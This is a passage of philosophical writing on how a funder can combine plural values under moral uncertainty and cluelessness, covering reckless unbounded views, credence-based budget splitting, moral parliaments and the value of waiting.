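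Adding more values does not by itself remove the problem. Beckstead and Thomas note that a theory can include equality or perfection alongside wellbeing and still put no limit on value. If a funder adds her values together with fixed weights, one unlimited value can outweigh the rest even at a weight of 1%. Similarly, if she handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected choiceworthiness, any credence in a reckless view makes the whole decision reckless.

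Other methods of combination do limit the influence of a reckless view. If the funder has 1% credence in such a view and divides her budget by credence, the view determines how 1% of the money is spent, even if it implies that 10^30 lives are at stake. In a parliament of 100 delegates, one delegate would represent it. These methods work by ignoring or rescaling the stakes, so a funder who wants this protection has to accept that they would also give little weight to an unlikely view that happened to be right about an enormous loss.

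Pluralists have a clearer advantage in dealing with cluelessness. A government that wants to make its own weapons laboratory safe can appeal to Ross's duty not to harm people, without estimating the laboratory's effect on the next million years. DiGiovanni agrees that honesty and compassion can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. But a pluralist who also cares about future generations cannot use that value to choose between working on AGI safety and working on pandemics.

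Keeping options open is an appealing response to both kinds of ignorance, since later generations may understand the consequences better. Quasi-option value can justify waiting when the decision-maker knows roughly what she might lose by waiting and what she might learn. DiGiovanni doubts that this reasoning extends to the far future. A foundation that saves its money may lead others to save too, and leave an urgent project unfunded. Research may draw attention to a strategy that turns out worse than the one it replaced. A funder who can't foresee the long-run effects of a grant needs some reason to think she can foresee the effects of keeping the money.
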